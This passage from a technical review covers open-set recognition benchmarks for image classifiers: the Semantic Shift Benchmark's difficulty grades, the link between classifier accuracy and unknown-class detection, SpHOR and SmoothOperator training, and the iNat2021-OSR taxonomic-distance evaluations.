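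The practical value of these detectors also depends on how common unknowns are. The table repeats the earlier calculation for the average aircraft scores, with 100 unknowns among 10,000 images. Every method produces the same number of false alarms because the TNR95 threshold rejects 5% of the known images.

| Detector and type of unknown | Unknowns caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
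|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, new aircraft variants | 21 | 495 | 4% |
| MixOE-cut, new aircraft variants | 29 | 495 | 6% |
| MSP, coarse-grained unknowns | 71 | 495 | 13% |
| OE, coarse-grained unknowns | 99 | 495 | 17% |

MixOE-cut finds eight more new aircraft than MSP for the same number of false alarms. Even with a perfect TNR95, five out of six of a detector's flags would be false alarms, because known images are much more common than unknown ones. Lowering the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would also miss more unknown images.

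If a tenth of the images were unknown instead of a hundredth, the same MSP detector would catch 214 new aircraft and raise 450 false alarms, so about a third of its flags would be correct. Some false alarms are also useful because they lead a reviewer to misclassified images. The classifier mislabels about one in ten known aircraft, and its softmax probabilities tend to be lower on those images.

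## Splits graded by attributes and names: the Semantic Shift Benchmark

In the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), Vaze and colleagues control how similar the held-out classes are to the known ones. They fix one set of known classes per dataset and grade every held-out class as Easy, Medium or Hard by how much it has in common with a known class. The grades come from attributes and names that people gave the classes, not from any detector's mistakes, so they don't favour a particular detector.

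| Dataset | Known classes | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 100 | 32 | 34 | 34 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 50 | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| Stanford Cars | 98 | 76 | none | 22 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | none | 1,000 |

The aircraft version holds out 50 variants, whereas Zhang and colleagues hold out 10, so one unusual variant has less influence on its score. But the classifier learns only 50 variants instead of 90.

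### How the held-out classes get their grades

For birds, Vaze and colleagues use the 312 visual attributes of CUB. They build a matrix with one row per species and one column per attribute. Each entry is the share of that species' images in which annotators marked the attribute. The entries are frequencies because images of one species differ: a branch may hide the feet, and a female may lack the male's colours. Here is a small version with three invented birds and four attributes:

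| Bird | Hooked bill | Yellow breast | Webbed feet | Crest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reed finch (known) | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bay gull (known) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Dune finch (held out) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The similarity of two species is the cosine of the angle between their rows mᵢ and mⱼ:

Sᵢⱼ = (mᵢ · mⱼ) / (‖mᵢ‖ ‖mⱼ‖)

The two known rows have length 1 and the dune finch's row has length 0.9. The dune finch's similarity to the reed finch is therefore (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6) / 0.9 = 0.91, and its similarity to the bay gull is (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.9 = 0.31. Only the larger number matters, because Vaze and colleagues rank all held-out species by their similarity to the nearest known species. They then cut the ranking into three bins, and a species at 0.91 would probably fall in the Hard bin.

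The aircraft grades are based on the label hierarchy. A held-out variant is Easy if no known variant has the same manufacturer, Medium if it shares a manufacturer but not a family with a known variant, and Hard if it shares a family with one. If the 737-700 is the only known Boeing, then the 737-800 is Hard and any 747 is Medium. This grading is based on the assumption that aircraft from the same manufacturer look more alike than aircraft from different manufacturers, which holds better for some manufacturers than for others.

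Class names in Stanford Cars consist of a make, a model, a body type and a year, as in "Aston Martin V8 Vantage Convertible 2012". A Hard car differs from a known one only in its year, a Medium car has the same make and model but another body type, and an Easy car shares only the make. Vaze and colleagues found that Medium and Hard cars were about equally similar to the known ones, so they merged the two grades. They call the car grades the most difficult to define, because the names don't always reflect how similar two cars are. For example, a new model year may bring a complete redesign or no visible change.

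A grade therefore means something different in each dataset. An Easy car shares its make with a known class, but no known class shares an Easy aircraft's manufacturer.

### Two choices that affect the difficulty

Vaze and colleagues chose the CUB split by drawing a million random sets of 100 known species and keeping the set that gave the hardest held-out species. If the difficulty of random sets follows a bell curve, the most extreme of a million lies almost five standard deviations from the average. CUB is therefore a stress test, and its scores are a poor guide to how a detector would do on an average selection of new birds. They also can't be compared with scores on random splits. Because everybody uses the same split, repeated runs measure only how much results vary with training, not how much they depend on the choice of classes.

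The second choice concerns ImageNet, for which Vaze and colleagues select held-out classes from ImageNet-21K-P, a larger collection of about 11,000 categories. *The Semantic Shift Benchmark*, a workshop abstract on these splits, identifies the hierarchy they use as WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree. In this tree, an elephant is a placental, which is a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal. The distance between two classes is the length of the path that connects them. Vaze and colleagues add up a class's distances to all 1,000 known classes, whereas in the fine-grained datasets they look for the nearest known class.

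The two measures can disagree. Suppose the known classes are nine dog breeds and one mushroom, and the distances in the tree are as follows:

| Held-out class | Distance to each dog breed | Distance to the known mushroom | Nearest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second mushroom | 12 | 2 | 2 | 110 |
| A cat | 6 | 12 | 6 | 66 |

The second mushroom is harder when difficulty is measured by the nearest class, but the cat is harder when it is measured by the sum, because the cat is moderately close to nine classes. The classifier is probably more likely to mistake the second mushroom for a known class, since one close match is enough to cause a confident wrong answer. The sum tends to rate held-out classes as harder when they are near the most crowded parts of the tree. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds among its 1,000 classes, so a new mammal tends to count as hard, while a new object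 with a single lookalike may count as easy.

The ImageNet grades still separate easier from harder classes. The two methods that Vaze and colleagues tested had an AUROC five to six points lower on the Hard split than on the Easy split. Openness, an older measure of difficulty, depends only on the numbers of known and unknown classes. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen unknown classes lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. AUROC is an average over pairs of images, so adding more classes of the same kind shouldn't change it much.

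### Scores by grade

Vaze and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 448-pixel images for 600 epochs (passes through the training set), with random image distortions. They started from weights trained without labels on photographs of scenes rather than on ImageNet, which overlaps with the held-out classes. They rated images by their maximum logit score (MLS) and compared this with ARPL+, a version of Adversarial Reciprocal Point Learning with improved training. For each known class, ARPL learns a point in feature space that represents everything outside the class, so images of the class should lie far from that point.

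The table gives AUROC on the easy and hard splits. "Hard" here includes the Medium classes, as it does in all the main results of Vaze and colleagues.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the MLS network | MLS, easy / hard | ARPL+, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 86.2% | 88.3 / 79.3 | 83.5 / 75.5 |
| Aircraft | 91.7% | 90.7 / 82.3 | 87.0 / 77.7 |
| Cars | 97.1% | 94.0 / 82.2 | 94.8 / 83.6 |
| ImageNet | 78.8% | 78.7 / 72.8 | 79.3 / 74.0 |

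The AUROC figures for cars come from two Wizwand leaderboard pages, *Open-Set Recognition on SCars Semantic Shift Benchmark (Easy)* and *Open-Set Recognition on SCars Semantic Shift Benchmark (Hard)*. The aircraft accuracy comes from *Spatial-Temporal Attention Network for Open-Set Fine-Grained Image Recognition* (Sun, Wang and Dong, 2022), which lists the same MLS results under another name and keeps the Medium and Hard classes separate. Vaze and colleagues report average precision by grade. The last column gives the average precision of a random ranking, which equals the share of unknown images in each test.

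| Dataset and grade | AUROC of MLS | Average precision of MLS | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, Easy | 88.3% | 67.1% | 24% |
| CUB, Medium | 82.3% | 58.2% | 26% |
| CUB, Hard | 76.3% | 47.2% | 26% |
| Aircraft, Easy | 90.7% | 69.2% | 29% |
| Aircraft, Medium | 86.4% | 58.2% | 25% |
| Aircraft, Hard | 77.6% | 39.6% | 21% |

Scores fall at every step, so the grades track difficulty for this detector. The largest drop, almost nine points, is between Medium and Hard aircraft, where the held-out variant begins to share a family with a known one. The merged figure of 82.3% for aircraft does not show this drop. Fleischmann and colleagues also found that a missing variant was much harder to detect than a missing family.

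Average precision for aircraft falls by 19 points at the same step, partly because there are fewer Hard images. Even a random ranking would lose almost five points. On ImageNet, average precision is biased upward because half of the test images are unknown. MLS has a higher average precision on hard ImageNet classes (68.6%) than on Hard birds (47.2%), despite a lower AUROC.

### What the classifier's mistakes contribute

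A third measure, the open-set classification rate (OSCR), combines naming with rejection. It is the area under a curve that plots, across thresholds, the share of known images the classifier both accepts and names correctly against the share of unknown images it accepts. This area equals the chance that a random known image gets the right name and scores higher than a random unknown one.

On CUB, the MLS network has an OSCR of 79.8% on the easy split and 73.1% on the hard one. Together with AUROC and accuracy, these figures reveal how the correctly and incorrectly named birds score. On the hard split, 73.1 of the 79.3 AUROC points come from the 86.2% of known images that the classifier names correctly, and the other 6.2 come from the 13.8% that it gets wrong. Dividing gives the chance that each kind of known image outranks an unknown one:

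| Known bird image | Outranks an easy unknown | Outranks a hard unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Named correctly | 93% | 85% |
| Named incorrectly | 62% | 45% |

Misnamed known birds therefore score slightly lower than hard new species, so fixing these errors is one way a better classifier would help. If it named every known bird correctly, all of those images scored like the ones it already gets right, and nothing else changed, AUROC on the hard split would rise from 79% to 85%. Any further gain would have to come from lower scores for the new species or higher scores for known birds that the classifier already recognises.

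The car results support the same conclusion. The car classifier has 97.1% accuracy on known classes, but its AUROC on the hard split is no better than that of the aircraft classifier, which has 91.7% accuracy.

### Is a good classifier all you need?

Vaze and colleagues ask this question in the title of their paper and conclude that they don't have enough evidence to say no. They first observe that networks that classify known images more accurately are usually also better at detecting new classes. They trained a small network with MSP and two versions of ARPL on five standard benchmarks, including MNIST digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC. That figure pools datasets of very different difficulty, so part of the correlation may only reflect that digits are easy to classify and easy to tell apart from new digits.

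TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, gives cleaner evidence because only the training changes. All rows here use the maximum logit:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, simple cropping | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 epochs, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| The same with stronger image distortions | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| The same with a gradual start to the learning rate | 82.5% | 78.4% |
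| The same with label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Five such networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% |

Papers had long quoted an AUROC of 57.7% for the standard baseline on this test, a figure Vaze and colleagues traced to networks trained for only 30 epochs. The best earlier specialised method with the same small network reached 79.3%, so a large part of the apparent progress in open-set recognition came from comparison with a badly trained baseline. With the same improved training, the strongest version of ARPL scored 82.5%, half a point below plain MLS.

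In the table, the steps before label smoothing raised accuracy by 18 points and AUROC by 9. Label smoothing raised accuracy by fewer than 2 points but AUROC by almost 5, so it must improve detection in some way besides making the classifier more accurate.

Vaze and colleagues compared networks of many designs on ImageNet. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 on the Hard split and 0.63 on the Easy split, so accuracy accounts for about 77% and 40% of the variation in AUROC. Among ResNets of different sizes, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00. A vision transformer had a higher AUROC than its accuracy would predict, but it had learned some of the "unknown" categories during pretraining.

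#### The calibration argument

Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every p, it is right on a fraction p of the images to which it gives a confidence of p. Minimizing the cross-entropy loss on unlimited data would produce perfect calibration. A network with a lower test error should be closer to this minimum and thus better calibrated, so its low confidence would be a more reliable sign that something is wrong, for example that the image shows a new class.

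The argument's last step doesn't follow, because calibration describes confidence only on images of known classes. A classifier trained on 100 bird species can be perfectly calibrated on those species and still assign 99% confidence to an image of a new species. Even on known images, calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and assigns every image 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't rank one image above another.

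The recipe that works best also departs from the theory. Label smoothing replaces the correct label y with

y′ = (1 − ε) · y + ε · U

where U again gives each of the K known classes a probability of 1/K. For TinyImageNet, Vaze and colleagues chose ε = 0.9. With 20 known classes, the formula sets the target for the correct class at only 14.5%. A network that matched this target would be severely underconfident, since it is right 84% of the time. The maximum logit isn't a probability either. Vaze and colleagues attribute its success to the smaller magnitude of features from new classes, which doesn't depend on calibration.

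#### Equal accuracy, different detection

The benchmark's own results provide some of the best evidence against a simple link between accuracy and AUROC. On CUB, MLS and ARPL+ differ by only 0.3 points in accuracy, but MLS's AUROC is 4.8 points higher on the easy split and 3.8 points higher on the hard one. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, ARPL and MLS both classify 91.7% of known aircraft correctly, but on the Hard variants ARPL has an AUROC of 67.4% and MLS has 77.6%.

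Accuracy also can't help with the choice of a score, because most scoring methods leave the classifier's answers unchanged, as van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*. MSP and MLS on one network therefore have identical accuracy, whatever their AUROC. The same paper gives a reason not to rely on the small benchmarks. Methods that train on outliers and work by changing the magnitude of features, including outlier exposure, did well with four CIFAR-10 classes but could fall below the baseline on ImageNet, where the outliers resembled known classes more closely. This finding doesn't apply to networks trained without outliers, like those behind the 0.95 correlation. A later benchmark of iNaturalist species provides further evidence that accuracy and detection performance can diverge.

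A good classifier also does not always detect coarse-grained unknowns. Vaze and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used MLS to detect CIFAR-10 images, which are similar to the training images, and random noise, which should be easy to detect.

| Detector for a CIFAR-100 classifier | Noise | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 95.7% | 86.9% | 75.7% |
| MLS | 73.5% | 83.3% | 77.7% |
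| MLS with a stronger classifier | 78.9% | 88.9% | 83.2% |

The stronger classifier has a higher AUROC on all three tests, but it still detects noise less well than it detects CIFAR-10 images. Outlier exposure has the opposite strengths, much as it did on the random splits of birds and aircraft.

So anyone who claims that a new method detects unknown classes better should report its accuracy and compare the method with an equally well-trained baseline. This part of Vaze and colleagues' case is well supported, but it doesn't imply that accuracy is the only thing worth improving.

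### SpHOR: training the features first

In *SpHOR*, Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025) test whether features designed for open-set recognition can do better than those of an ordinary classifier. Their method first trains the part of the network that produces features, then trains a normal linear classifier on the finished features.

During the first stage, the network turns each image into a vector z of length 1, a point on a sphere. Each known class k has its own direction μₖ on the sphere, which the training also adjusts. The probability of class k is

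Pₖ = exp(z · μₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(z · μⱼ / τ)

where τ is a constant. Because all vectors have length 1, z · μₖ depends only on the angle between the image and the class. The loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the label. An extra term pushes the class directions towards right angles, so that classes share as few features as possible. The training also uses label smoothing and Mixup, the blending of two known images that Zhang and colleagues had found helpful for held-out cars.

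Bahavan and colleagues could not get the scene-trained weights that Vaze and colleagues used, so they retrained all methods, both from ImageNet weights and from scratch. The next table shows their results from ImageNet weights, all with the maximum logit. SupCon (supervised contrastive learning) also trains the features first, by pulling images of the same class together and pushing other images away.

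| Training | CUB accuracy | CUB AUROC, easy / hard | Aircraft accuracy | Aircraft AUROC, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe of Vaze and colleagues | 85.2% | 83.2 / 74.0 | 80.2% | 85.2 / 73.7 |
| The same with Mixup | 88.3% | 86.2 / 78.0 | 81.3% | 87.3 / 75.3 |
| SupCon | 78.2% | 88.5 / 75.4 | 88.9% | 83.0 / 79.9 |
| SpHOR | 90.8% | 91.7 / 83.3 | 90.6% | 91.5 / 81.1 |

SpHOR has the highest accuracy and AUROC on both datasets. SupCon is the exception to the correlation between the two. On CUB, it is seven points less accurate than the standard recipe but detects new birds better on both splits. On aircraft, it is nearly nine points more accurate but worse at detecting new aircraft on the easy split.

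The size of SpHOR's lead is uncertain because the baseline looks weak. Vaze and colleagues' own networks were 91.7% accurate on aircraft and 97.1% on cars, but the new run of their recipe reached only 80.2% and 89.3%. The two runs started from different weights, so the original scores aren't a fair comparison either. But the ImageNet weights used in the new run usually help, so such a large loss of accuracy suggests that the training settings didn't suit them. Vaze and colleagues had also found undertrained baselines in earlier work. Without pretraining, SpHOR's lead on the hard split of CUB is much larger (77.5% against 61.8%), but that baseline classifies only 53% of known birds correctly.

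A test of SpHOR's components avoids this problem by changing only one at a time. The figures are averages over birds, aircraft and cars.

| First-stage training | Accuracy | AUROC, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Neither Mixup nor label smoothing | 89.6% | 86.9 / 79.4 |
| Label smoothing only | 89.0% | 90.2 / 79.1 |
| Mixup only | 91.7% | 91.3 / 80.9 |
| Both | 92.6% | 93.0 / 83.2 |

Label smoothing alone slightly lowers accuracy but raises AUROC on the easy split by more than three points. It helps on the hard split only when combined with Mixup. To find out why, Bahavan and colleagues examined the trained network's features. Label smoothing made the length of a feature vector a better indicator of whether its class was known, but it also moved new classes closer in angle to known ones. Mixup had the opposite effect on both. When the two were combined, length remained informative and some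 of the separation in angle returned.

The term for right angles, one of the method's three named innovations, matters less. When training started from ImageNet weights, removing the term raised hard AUROC by 1.2 points on aircraft and by less on birds and cars. When training started from scratch, the term helped on birds and cars but not on aircraft.

### SmoothOperator: adjusting the smoothing per image

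Three of the same researchers and a fourth colleague returned to label smoothing in October 2026. Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothOperator*, argue that one smoothing coefficient for all images is wasteful. An image that the network already places clearly in its class doesn't need a strong pull towards that class, while an ambiguous one does. They measure this by u, the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the right one, and set the coefficient for each image to

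εᵢ = 2ε / (1 + exp(α · uᵢ))

Here ε is the ordinary smoothing coefficient, and the positive constant α controls how strongly the adjustment depends on u. A larger coefficient means more smoothing and a weaker pull towards the correct class. With ε = 0.2 and α = 4, an image with u = −0.9 (clearly right) gets a coefficient of 0.39, one with u = 0 (a tie) keeps 0.2, and one with u = 0.5 (clearly wrong) gets 0.05.

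Like Zhang and colleagues, they tuned their method on a coarse-grained task, choosing α with images from other fine-grained datasets as the unknowns. All networks started from weights trained with scene labels and used 224-pixel images. These are their AUROC figures on the easy and hard splits, averaged over three runs with MSP as the score:

| Training | CUB | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
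| Cross-entropy | 73.2 / 68.4 | 76.9 / 75.1 | 87.5 / 79.5 |
| SupCon | 76.7 / 68.8 | 80.3 / 74.8 | 88.5 / 78.7 |
| SpHOR | 80.8 / 72.2 | 84.4 / 78.0 | 90.3 / 81.4 |
| SpHOR with SmoothOperator | 81.8 / 72.6 | 84.6 / 77.9 | 90.9 / 81.6 |

SpHOR again outperforms ordinary training in this second setting, by two to four points on the hard splits and more on the easy ones. SmoothOperator adds at most about one point on the easy splits and less than half a point on the hard ones. These gains are mostly comparable to the variation between runs. The paper's largest reported gain, 4.7%, is the relative increase in OSCR on hard aircraft with SupCon as the base method, where OSCR rose three points, from 64.5% to 67.5%.

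The method does change the features as intended. Classes became more compact in 11 of 12 combinations of method and dataset, and their centres moved further apart in all 12. These consistent changes help little on the hard splits, which suggests that the arrangement of the known classes is not the main obstacle there. A new species can still fall inside a compact cluster if the network does not distinguish it from a known one.

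MSP and MLS can also be compared on the same networks, across four training methods and three datasets. Without SmoothOperator, MLS has the higher AUROC on the easy split in all 12 combinations, while MSP is ahead on the hard split in 10, usually by less than a point. The random splits showed a similar pattern with coarse-grained and fine-grained unknowns, but with larger differences. Vaze and colleagues' preference for MLS may therefore depend on how close the unknown classes are to the known ones.

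### Which published scores are comparable

The same method can score very differently in different set-ups. Here is SpHOR on the same CUB split, each time with the maximum logit:

| Set-up | Accuracy | AUROC, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet weights (2025) | 90.8% | 91.7 / 83.3 |
| No pretraining (2025) | 82.7% | 87.5 / 77.5 |
| Scene-trained weights, 224-pixel images (2026) | 77.1% | 82.2 / 70.9 |

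The hard AUROC varies by 12 points, far more than most competing methods differ within one set-up. These scores therefore don't show that SpHOR with ImageNet weights (83.3%) is four points better than the original MLS network (79.3%), or that SpHOR had become worse by 2026. The starting weights matter especially because ImageNet contains classes that overlap with the held-out ones.

The highest scores discussed here come from Sun and colleagues, who used a different kind of network, a Swin transformer trained on ImageNet-22K, an even larger collection. They noticed that it often paid attention to the sky or the runway when classifying aircraft. Their method, STAN, combines features from four stages of the transformer in sequence, using a component that learns which information to keep.

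| Network | CUB accuracy | CUB AUROC, Easy / Medium / Hard | Aircraft accuracy | Aircraft AUROC, Easy / Medium / Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin transformer | 94.9% | 94.5 / 87.5 / 80.4 | 89.6% | 84.8 / 82.7 / 72.3 |
| STAN | 95.9% | 96.5 / 92.2 / 86.0 | 92.7% | 93.2 / 89.7 / 84.0 |

The rows share a backbone and its pretraining, so the comparison is fair. On CUB, STAN again improves detection much more than accuracy, raising Hard AUROC by almost six points and accuracy by one. The ordinary transformer isn't always better than a ResNet, since MLS with a ResNet-50 reached 77.6% on the Hard aircraft split. Sun and colleagues' car results aren't comparable with other SSB scores because they use a different split, with the first 98 classes known.

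They also added a coarse-grained test, which SSB lacks, by showing birds and cars to networks that had learned the 50 known aircraft. They measured macro-F1, which counts "unknown" as one more class and so depends on both correct names and correct rejections. STAN scored 0.91 with cars but only 0.56 with birds, and every other method they compared also did much worse with birds. This may be partly because birds in flight appear against the sky, as aircraft do. Image size may also matter, because Sun and colleagues used 448-pixel images for aircraft and birds but 224-pixel images for cars.

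The ImageNet part of SSB is also used as a near out-of-distribution test for general-purpose detectors. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests detectors on a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, using the Hard split and several outside datasets. ASH-S, a detector that removes the smallest feature values and enlarges the rest, has an AUROC of 81.7% on the Hard split and 95.9% on photographs from iNaturalist. The classifier covers only a fifth of the classes that Vaze and colleagues used to grade the split, so "Hard" no longer describes the split's distance from the classifier's known classes.

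Some papers report results on the "Semantic Shift Benchmark" for a different task. *SIEFormer* (2026) uses the name for CUB, Stanford Cars and FGVC-Aircraft in generalised category discovery, where a model must sort unlabelled images into known and new classes. Unlike an open-set detector, a model for this task trains on unlabelled images of the new classes.

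## Distance counted in a taxonomy: birds and insects from iNaturalist

In the bird data of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, even the easiest held-out classes are bird species. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) introduces iNat2021-OSR, a benchmark that places both close relatives and completely different organisms on one scale of taxonomic distance. Its images come from iNat2021, which contains 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species from the citizen-science platform iNaturalist. The classifier learns 745 bird species in one version of the benchmark and 1,501 insect species in the other. Almost all the remaining species, including plants and fungi, serve as unknowns.

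### From the same genus to another kingdom

Biologists group species into genera, genera into families, and so on up to kingdoms. Lang and colleagues count the levels from an unknown species up to the first group that also contains a known species, and they call each level a hop. The examples below assume that the mallard is the closest known relative of each unknown species.

| Hops | Smallest group shared with a known species | Example for the mallard | Unknown species, bird version | Unknown species, insect version |
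|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genus | Northern pintail | 297 | 505 |
| 2 | Family | Canada goose | 180 | 333 |
| 3 | Order | Horned screamer | 170 | 99 |
| 4 | Class (all birds or all insects) | Ostrich | 94 | 88 |
| 5 | Phylum | Frog | 930 | 226 |
| 6 | Kingdom (all animals) | Honeybee | 2,972 | 2,636 |
| 7 | Domain (animals, plants and fungi) | Oak | 4,607 | 4,587 |

Lang and colleagues create the unknowns at 1 to 4 hops by holding out whole groups, always leaving a sister group among the known classes. For example, if they hold out every goose in the Canada goose's genus, these geese are 2 hops away as long as another genus of the duck family stays in training. They choose the groups at random but exclude those with the most photographs from the selection, which keeps the training set large. The bird classifier is trained on 210,323 images, or about 280 per species, several times as many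 as in the splits by Zhang and colleagues.

Because whole groups are held out together, the number of species can make a test look broader than it is. The 94 birds at 4 hops belong to only six orders, so one unusual order can noticeably change the score. The 297 birds at 1 hop come from 118 genera and are a much better sample.

### One source of images and no pretraining

The photos of the mallard, the frog and the oak all come from the same platform, which removes many of the incidental differences between datasets that Ahmed and Courville warned about. Photographic habits still differ, though. For example, people tend to photograph insects from close up and birds from a distance.

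iNat2021 is also large enough to train networks from scratch, which avoids any overlap between pretraining images and held-out classes. ImageNet has 269 categories of wild animals that could overlap with iNat2021. Lang and colleagues instead train their ResNet-50 networks from random weights, which probably lowers accuracy somewhat. The networks correctly classify 67.4% of known birds and 82.9% of known insects.

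### Detection scores by distance

Lang and colleagues compare three scores. MLS is the maximum logit, as before. The nearest-neighbour score measures how close an image lies to the most similar training image, after scaling all feature vectors to length 1:

S(x) = −minᵢ ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖

The disagreement score needs several networks trained from different random starting points, in this case five. It compares the probabilities pₘ of each network with their average p̄:

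S(x) = −Σₘ KL(p̄ ‖ pₘ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. A made-up case with two networks and two known classes shows what this score can miss:

| Network A | Network B | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, 1% | 99%, 1% | 0 |
| 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0 |
| 90%, 10% | 10%, 90% | −1.02 |

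The first two images get the same score, although both networks are sure about one and completely unsure about the other. A new species that all networks mistake for the same known relative also gets the highest possible score. This may be one reason why disagreement detects close relatives less well than MLS does. These are the AUROC figures at 1 hop, using five networks for every score:

| Score | Birds | Insects |
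|---|---|---|
| MLS | 70.1% | 78.0% |
| Disagreement | 67.0% | 74.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 64.1% | 72.6% |

A single network with MLS averages 68.0% on birds and 75.3% on insects. This means it scores a new bird species as more familiar than a known one in almost a third of pairs. The insects may be easier partly because they have fewer close relatives in the training set, where the known insects average 1.4 species per genus and the known birds average two. The insect classifier's higher accuracy may also help, since images of known species tend to get low scores when they are misclassified.

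AUROC generally rises with distance for all three scores. MLS is the best from 1 to 6 hops, and disagreement is the best at 7. The lead of MLS over disagreement shrinks between 4 and 5 hops, where the unknowns stop being birds (or insects). The nearest-neighbour score is the worst at both the shortest and the longest distances. Scaling the feature vectors to length 1 improves it considerably for close relatives but not for the most distant unknowns, for which the original lengths contain useful information.

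The ranking of detectors thus depends on distance here, as it did on the random aircraft splits. The comparison leaves out MSP, so it doesn't test whether MSP also slightly outperforms MLS on 1-hop species, as it does on the hard splits of the Semantic Shift Benchmark.

The upward trend has one exception, a drop from 6 to 7 hops. Detectors find it harder to recognise plants and fungi as unknown than molluscs or spiders, although plants are more distant relatives of birds. Lang and colleagues suggest that this is because plants often fill the background of the training photographs. A picture of a shrub looks much like a picture of a warbler in a shrub. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and could be tested by removing the backgrounds from the training images and checking whether the drop disappears.

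#### Confident mistakes

Lang and colleagues use the term "familiarity trap" for a classifier's tendency to confidently mistake new species for similar known ones. Their supplement shows eight photographs of 1-hop birds that got some of the highest maximum logits. The classifier assigned each bird to a known species from the same genus, and non-experts would struggle to tell the two species apart.

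The softmax confidence for these eight birds ranges from 63% to 100%. Two are below 65%, even though their maximum logits are among the highest, so other known species must have had high logits too. MSP would rate these two birds as more likely to be unknown species than MLS does, but it would not help with the four birds with confidence of 98% or more.

#### The same gap in a newer system

*DeepTaxon* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed classifier with a reference collection of 10,000 iNaturalist species. For each new photograph, it retrieves the 16 most similar species and four pictures of each. A vision-language model then compares these pictures with the photograph and either picks one of the species or rejects them all. The table shows how often the system correctly rejects images of categories missing from the collection. The MSP column uses a large vision transformer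 and a threshold that rejects at most 5% of the images the transformer identifies correctly.

| Unknown images | DeepTaxon | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 99.9% | 92.9% |
| Cars | 99.8% | 77.0% |
| Food | 95.7% | 74.5% |
| Flowers | 49.4% | 26.2% |
| Dogs | 42.9% | 33.1% |
| Butterflies | 15.6% | 9.2% |

The dog figures come from only 175 photographs in three categories, but the flowers and butterflies cover many more. The system beats MSP on all six datasets, yet it labels about five out of six new butterflies as known species. These figures are rejection rates for one setting, so they aren't comparable with AUROC.

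DeepTaxon's training included some ImageNet pictures that matched nothing in the iNaturalist collection. These could have made cars and aircraft easier to reject, but the model already rejected 99.7% of cars and 97.3% of aircraft before this training. The training raised the rejection rate for butterflies only from 13.2% to 15.6%.

### Species labels help with distant unknowns too

Lang and colleagues tested whether a detector needs to learn bird species if it only has to reject unknown orders. They trained separate networks on the same bird photographs with species, genus, family or order labels, then compared each coarser network with the species network. To get an order from the species network, for example, they looked up the order of the species it predicted.

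| Level tested | Accuracy of a network trained at that level | Accuracy of the species network |
|---|---|---|
| Genus | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Family | 71.2% | 78.3% |
| Order | 75.5% | 85.1% |

These figures average accuracy over groups, so small orders count as much as large ones. This may put the order network at a disadvantage, because the photographs are spread roughly evenly across species but very unevenly across orders.

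The network trained on species labels also detects unknowns better at 2, 3 and 4 hops than networks trained on coarser labels. At 2 hops, where the unknown genus is new, training on genus labels gives an AUROC of 76.0%. Training on family labels gives 77.4% at 3 hops, and training on order labels gives 73.2% at 4 hops.

Lang and colleagues attribute this to the species network's higher accuracy. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) offer the more direct explanation that a classifier becomes insensitive to features that don't help separate its classes. A network trained only to separate ducks from owls can ignore the colour of a duck's head, so it can't use that colour to detect a new duck species.

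They tested this with dogs from ImageNet. One network learned 100 breeds as separate classes, while another learned the same 100 breeds as a single class, "dog", alongside 99 classes of other things. The table gives AUROC with MSP.

| Unknown images | Breeds merged | Breeds separate |
|---|---|---|
| 26 new dog breeds | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| 20 classes of other things | 81.1% | 95.2% |

The first row is strong evidence for the explanation. Both networks had to separate the same known breeds from the same new ones, and the network without breed labels did little better than chance. The second row is harder to interpret because the difference of 14 points reflects both the labels and the choice of known classes. The network with separate breeds has only dogs as known classes, so any other object is far from them. The other network's known classes include 99 kinds of things besides dogs, so the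 unknown objects are closer to them.

Finer labels improve coarse classification only in some settings. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) describes experiments with two broad classes of four subclasses each. Training on the subclasses gave higher accuracy on small datasets and with large networks, but training directly on the two broad classes was better on larger datasets or with smaller networks. The result for birds may depend on having a few hundred photographs per species and a network as large as ResNet-50.

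Coarse labels can also be better for deciding which group an unknown species belongs to. In *ProHOC*, Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2025) trained one network for each level of a taxonomy and tested them on images of held-out classes. These networks placed 76.5% of unknown organisms from iNaturalist19, an earlier iNaturalist collection, in the right group, compared with 73.6% for a species network with pooled probabilities. The difference was larger on aircraft, at 67.3% against 50.3%.

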